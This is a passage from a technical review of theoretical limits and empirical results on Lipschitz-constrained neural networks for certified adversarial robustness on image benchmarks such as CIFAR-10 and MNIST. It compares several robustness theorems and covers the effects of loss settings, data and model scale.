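This is an argument against one way of bounding the slope, not against smoothness. Huster and colleagues also prove that if examples of different classes are always more than c apart, a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c can classify them all correctly and keep the label fixed within c/2 of each example. Their function puts a cone of height 1 or −1 on each training example, and they expect it to generalise poorly. GroupSort networks, which came later, can represent the absolute value function with a Lipschitz bound of exactly 1.

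### A stronger limit for ℓ∞

The difficulty is worse in ℓ∞ when there are many inputs. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies networks in which the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 1, and the activation function acts on each unit separately without amplifying changes. Its result covers every such activation, including the absolute value, so preserving the gradient's length is not enough to avoid the difficulty.

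For the logical OR of d bits, a nearest-neighbour classifier can guarantee a radius of 0.5 in ℓ∞ at every input, because any two different inputs are a distance of 1 apart. The networks in question can guarantee a radius of at most 1/(2d).

This follows from comparing the all-zero input with the d inputs that contain a single 1. Switching input i from 0 to 1 changes a first-layer unit by its i-th weight, so the absolute values of the d possible changes sum to at most 1. The activation cannot enlarge any of them. A unit in the next layer combines earlier units using weights whose absolute values also sum to at most 1, so the same limit applies to its d changes, and so on up to the logits. The limit for the gap between two logits is 2, so at least one of the d switches changes the gap by 2/d or less. That switch must also change the label, so the margin on one side of it is at most 1/d. The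 guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is half the margin. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, it is at most about 0.0006, less than a fifth of one brightness step.

Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are 1. They also show that these networks are hardly better than a constant at approximating the maximum of many numbers.

Units that compare their inputs avoid the problem. An ℓ∞-distance unit computes the largest difference between its inputs and a stored vector, and two layers of such units can represent any logical function. MaxMin, the pairwise form of GroupSort, needs more depth because it compares only two values at a time. When a MaxMin network with 784 inputs and nine layers or fewer approximates the maximum of its inputs, its worst-case error is at least 0.25. Earlier ℓ∞ studies had used at most four layers.

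In SortNet, Zhang and colleagues' own design, each unit computes a weighted sum of its sorted inputs, with weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ from the largest input to the smallest. Training avoids sorting by dropping each input with probability ρ and taking the largest that remains, which on average equals the weighted sum. SortNet certified 40.39% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, nearly twice BRONet's accuracy under attack at the same budget, though BRONet was built for ℓ2 guarantees. SortNet removes the theoretical obstacle, but it certified only 9.54% of images on a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet.

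### Fitting noisy labels smoothly

A different argument applies to any type of network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input values each, and a model with p parameters. They make three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, whose sizes grow at most polynomially with n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average: it differs from it by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this.
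- The labels are noisy. Even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ² > 0.

With high probability, every function f in the model class whose average squared training error is at most σ² − u then satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

Lip(f) ≥ (u/σ) · √(nd/p)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n × d is about 154 million. If we take these numbers at face value, a model with 50,000 parameters has a bound 55 times higher than one with 154 million parameters.

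The proof begins with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels of 1 and −1. To fit the labels, the function must equal 1 at about half the inputs and −1 at the rest. Isoperimetry makes at least one of these values rare, so the function takes it at a random input with probability of roughly exp(−d/L²). The chance of fitting all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters behaves like a collection of roughly exp(p) different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the theorem's bound, that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

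About nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit to the kinds of inputs Bubeck and Sellke consider, because a model can store all n training inputs, each with d coordinates, and put a smooth bump of the right height on each. Their theorem therefore allows smooth fits but requires the model to be large. The requirement applies only when the training error falls below the noise level, so stopping training at that level avoids it.

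Bubeck and Sellke speculatively estimate that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, based on replacing the number of pixels with a much smaller effective dimension. LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, is below that range. However, more parameters do not necessarily help. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, cites work showing that random features, a simple type of model, are not robust at any size.

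The bound depends heavily on the assumption about the inputs. Peter replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows heavier tails, and recovers the same bound only while the model's complexity is at most 61 times n. Beyond that, the bound weakens to about n√d/p, so a fixed Lipschitz constant requires only about n√d parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is 2.8 million instead of 154 million. Peter also constructs data for which the weaker bound is accurate, up to a constant, when the model is very large. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) does not assume isoperimetry at all. One of its bounds grows only as n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so that bound is almost uninformative.

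### Measuring the distance between classes

The case for optimism starts with the distance between images that have different labels. For each training and test image, Yang and colleagues found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in ℓ∞. The table shows the smallest distances they found. Restricted ImageNet uses only some of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Test to training | Training to training | Usual budget |
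|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

They first removed a few duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Every distance in the table is more than twice the usual budget, so the regions an attacker can reach from images of different classes do not overlap.

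If classes are at least 2r apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. An image of class y scores 0 for y and at least 2 for every other class. By the triangle inequality, moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so y still has the lowest score. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27/255, which is more than three times the usual limit on adversarial perturbations.

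Yang and colleagues use this to answer an example by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, in which accuracy and robustness conflict for every classifier. There, one input feature usually gives the correct label, and many others are only weakly related to the label. A classifier needs the weak features to reach the best accuracy, but an attacker with a large enough budget can reverse all of them. The classes overlap, and the attacker's budget is at least the distance between the class averages. Yang and colleagues found neither condition in the image datasets.

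However, the distances are weak evidence that anyone can learn such a classifier. The construction requires knowledge of every possible member of each class, not just the training images. Different photographs are also usually far apart in pixel space whatever their labels, so a dataset with shuffled labels would still look separated unless it contained near-duplicates. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to fit random CIFAR-100 labels, which shows that a network can be smooth on its training set without learning anything useful.

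### Smooth around which images?

Yang and colleagues also measured smoothness near the test images. For each image, they searched within the attack budget for the largest ratio of output change (summed over all outputs) to input change in ℓ∞, then averaged these ratios. The search took ten gradient steps, so it may have missed steeper slopes. The table shows CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy under ten steps of PGD. The last column is accuracy under attack on training images minus that on test images, in percentage points.

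| Training method | No attack | PGD | Local slope | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.7 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.5 | 3.9 |
| Local linearity | 91.44 | 22.05 | 94.7 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.2 | 49.9 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.0 | 44.6 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.1 | 42.7 |

The most robust networks are among the smoothest, but a low slope alone does not make a network robust, because robustness also depends on the margin. The gradient penalty gave nearly the same slope as adversarial training but only half the accuracy under attack.

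The adversarially trained network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly, but only 43.5% of attacked test images. It had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on the training images, and most of its failure on test images came from poor generalisation. Dropout reduced this problem but did not solve it. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% on unmodified images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack, and halved the local slope. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of adversarial training on unmodified images but slightly lowered it under attack.

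On MNIST, a smoothness constraint does not always reduce accuracy on unmodified images. The larger of two networks scored 99.59% on unmodified images and 98.73% under attack when trained using TRADES with β = 6, compared with 99.51% and 86.01% after ordinary training. With the smaller network, the same setting lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 1.7 percentage points.

### The loss function as a cause

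Béthune and colleagues prove that a 1-Lipschitz GroupSort network can classify two classes without error whenever a positive distance separates them. At every input, the signed distance to a boundary midway between the classes has the correct sign and is at least half the gap in size. GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely, so some network gets every sign right. The proof constrains the weights differently from the experiments, which use orthogonal matrices. Brau and colleagues caution that the approximation result does not immediately transfer to those ℓ2 networks, and that no equivalent is known for several outputs.

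Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the accuracy loss in practice to cross-entropy with default settings. They multiply the score f by a number τ before the sigmoid, so a high τ corresponds to a low temperature in Prach and Lampert's loss. With labels y of 1 and −1, the loss for small τ is approximately

log 2 − τ·y·f/2

Minimising it maximises the average of y·f, which is the average guaranteed radius with mistakes counted as negative.

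The zigzag example shows how this can reduce accuracy. Suppose class A has six points at 0 and four at 2, while class B has four at 1 and six at 3. The zigzag classifies all of them correctly, with an average y·f of 0.5. The straight line 1.5 − x has a higher average, 0.7, but classifies only 60% correctly, and shifting it can raise accuracy to at most 80%. The line has the lower cross-entropy at τ = 0.1 (0.660 against 0.668), but the zigzag has the lower cross-entropy at τ = 10 (0.007 against 2.0).

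After tuning either τ or the margin of a hinge loss, Béthune and colleagues reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network. But for a given network, settings that raised ordinary accuracy lowered robust accuracy.

They also prove that the number of examples needed to learn a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a fixed margin does not depend on the network's size, and conclude that such networks can grow without risk of overfitting. But LipNeXt did overfit on CIFAR-10 as it grew, and the bound is far too large to support their conclusion in practice. It uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, and their lower bound on this dimension exceeds 2^3072 for CIFAR-sized images and a margin of 0.5.

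### Where the assumptions differ

The theorems do not contradict each other, because they concern different functions and data.

| Source | Functions | Data | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huster and colleagues | ReLU networks with limited layer norms | Any | ℓ∞ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weight-limited networks with one-unit activations | Noise-free logical functions | ℓ∞ |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Any smooth family with p parameters | Noisy labels, isoperimetry | ℓ2 |
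| Yang and colleagues | Any function | Separated classes | Any, measured in ℓ∞ |
| Béthune and colleagues | GroupSort networks of any size | Separated classes | ℓ2 |

The sharpest difference is over label noise. If a positive distance separates the classes, the image determines the label, so σ² is zero and Bubeck and Sellke's theorem does not apply. If the labels are noisy, the same image can belong to either class, and no such distance exists. It is hard to tell from a finite dataset which case holds, because noisy examples in high dimensions also lie far apart. Even with noisy labels, Bubeck and Sellke agree with the optimists that a smooth fit exists, and disagree only about how many parameters it needs.

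Smoothness near the data is enough to resist attacks on those data, because an attacker can change each input only within a fixed budget. However, local smoothness is not obviously easier to achieve than global smoothness. Separated classes do not force a choice between the two, because Yang and colleagues' distance scores are smooth everywhere. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem limits only the steepest slope, and a model can fit noisy labels with a tiny average slope. But they also cite a 2019 result that applies even when robust fits are not smooth away from the data. Any family that can robustly fit arbitrary labels on every well-separated set of n points in d dimensions has a VC dimension of at least order nd.

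### The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets compared

The accuracy lost to two defences can be compared only if both face the same perturbation budget. On a CIFAR image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, about twelve times the usual certified radius of 0.141. A change of length 0.141 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 0.0025, or two thirds of one brightness step. Even the largest radius in the standard comparisons is only 108/255, or 0.42.

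A 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of √2 × 1.74 = 2.46 for its ℓ2 guarantee to cover the whole ℓ∞ budget. In Lai and colleagues' experiment with rewards for large margins, no example's margin exceeded 2.0. LipNeXt reaches 92.7% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, but it is protected against much smaller changes than adversarially trained networks are, so its accuracy does not show that certified networks lose less accuracy in exchange for robustness.

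Most CIFAR-10 images are far enough from other classes to allow larger radii. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of them are at an ℓ2 distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Half of that is 2.29, more than the 1.74 needed.

### More data and larger models

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert conclude that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and they stress the amount of training data. The certified accuracy of their 1-Lipschitz networks rose by about 5 points with each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set. If that trend continued, 20 more points would take 16 times as many images.

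Hu and colleagues added generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt network. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points on unmodified images, and certified accuracy rose by 6.0 points at a radius of 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. Doubling the network's size then raised accuracy on unmodified images by another 4.5 points, and certified accuracy by 2.5 and 0.9 points at the same two radii. The extra data therefore narrowed the gap between the two kinds of accuracy, while the larger network widened it again.

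The loss setting τ affects how much data a network needs. Béthune and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With a low τ, training and validation accuracy converged with fewer images, but at a low level. A higher τ allowed better accuracy, but more images were needed to close the gap.

The remaining gains from adversarial training seem to require far more computation. Brau and colleagues report that the network that reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Under the scaling law fitted to such networks, accuracy levels off at about 90%, and reaching that plateau would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.
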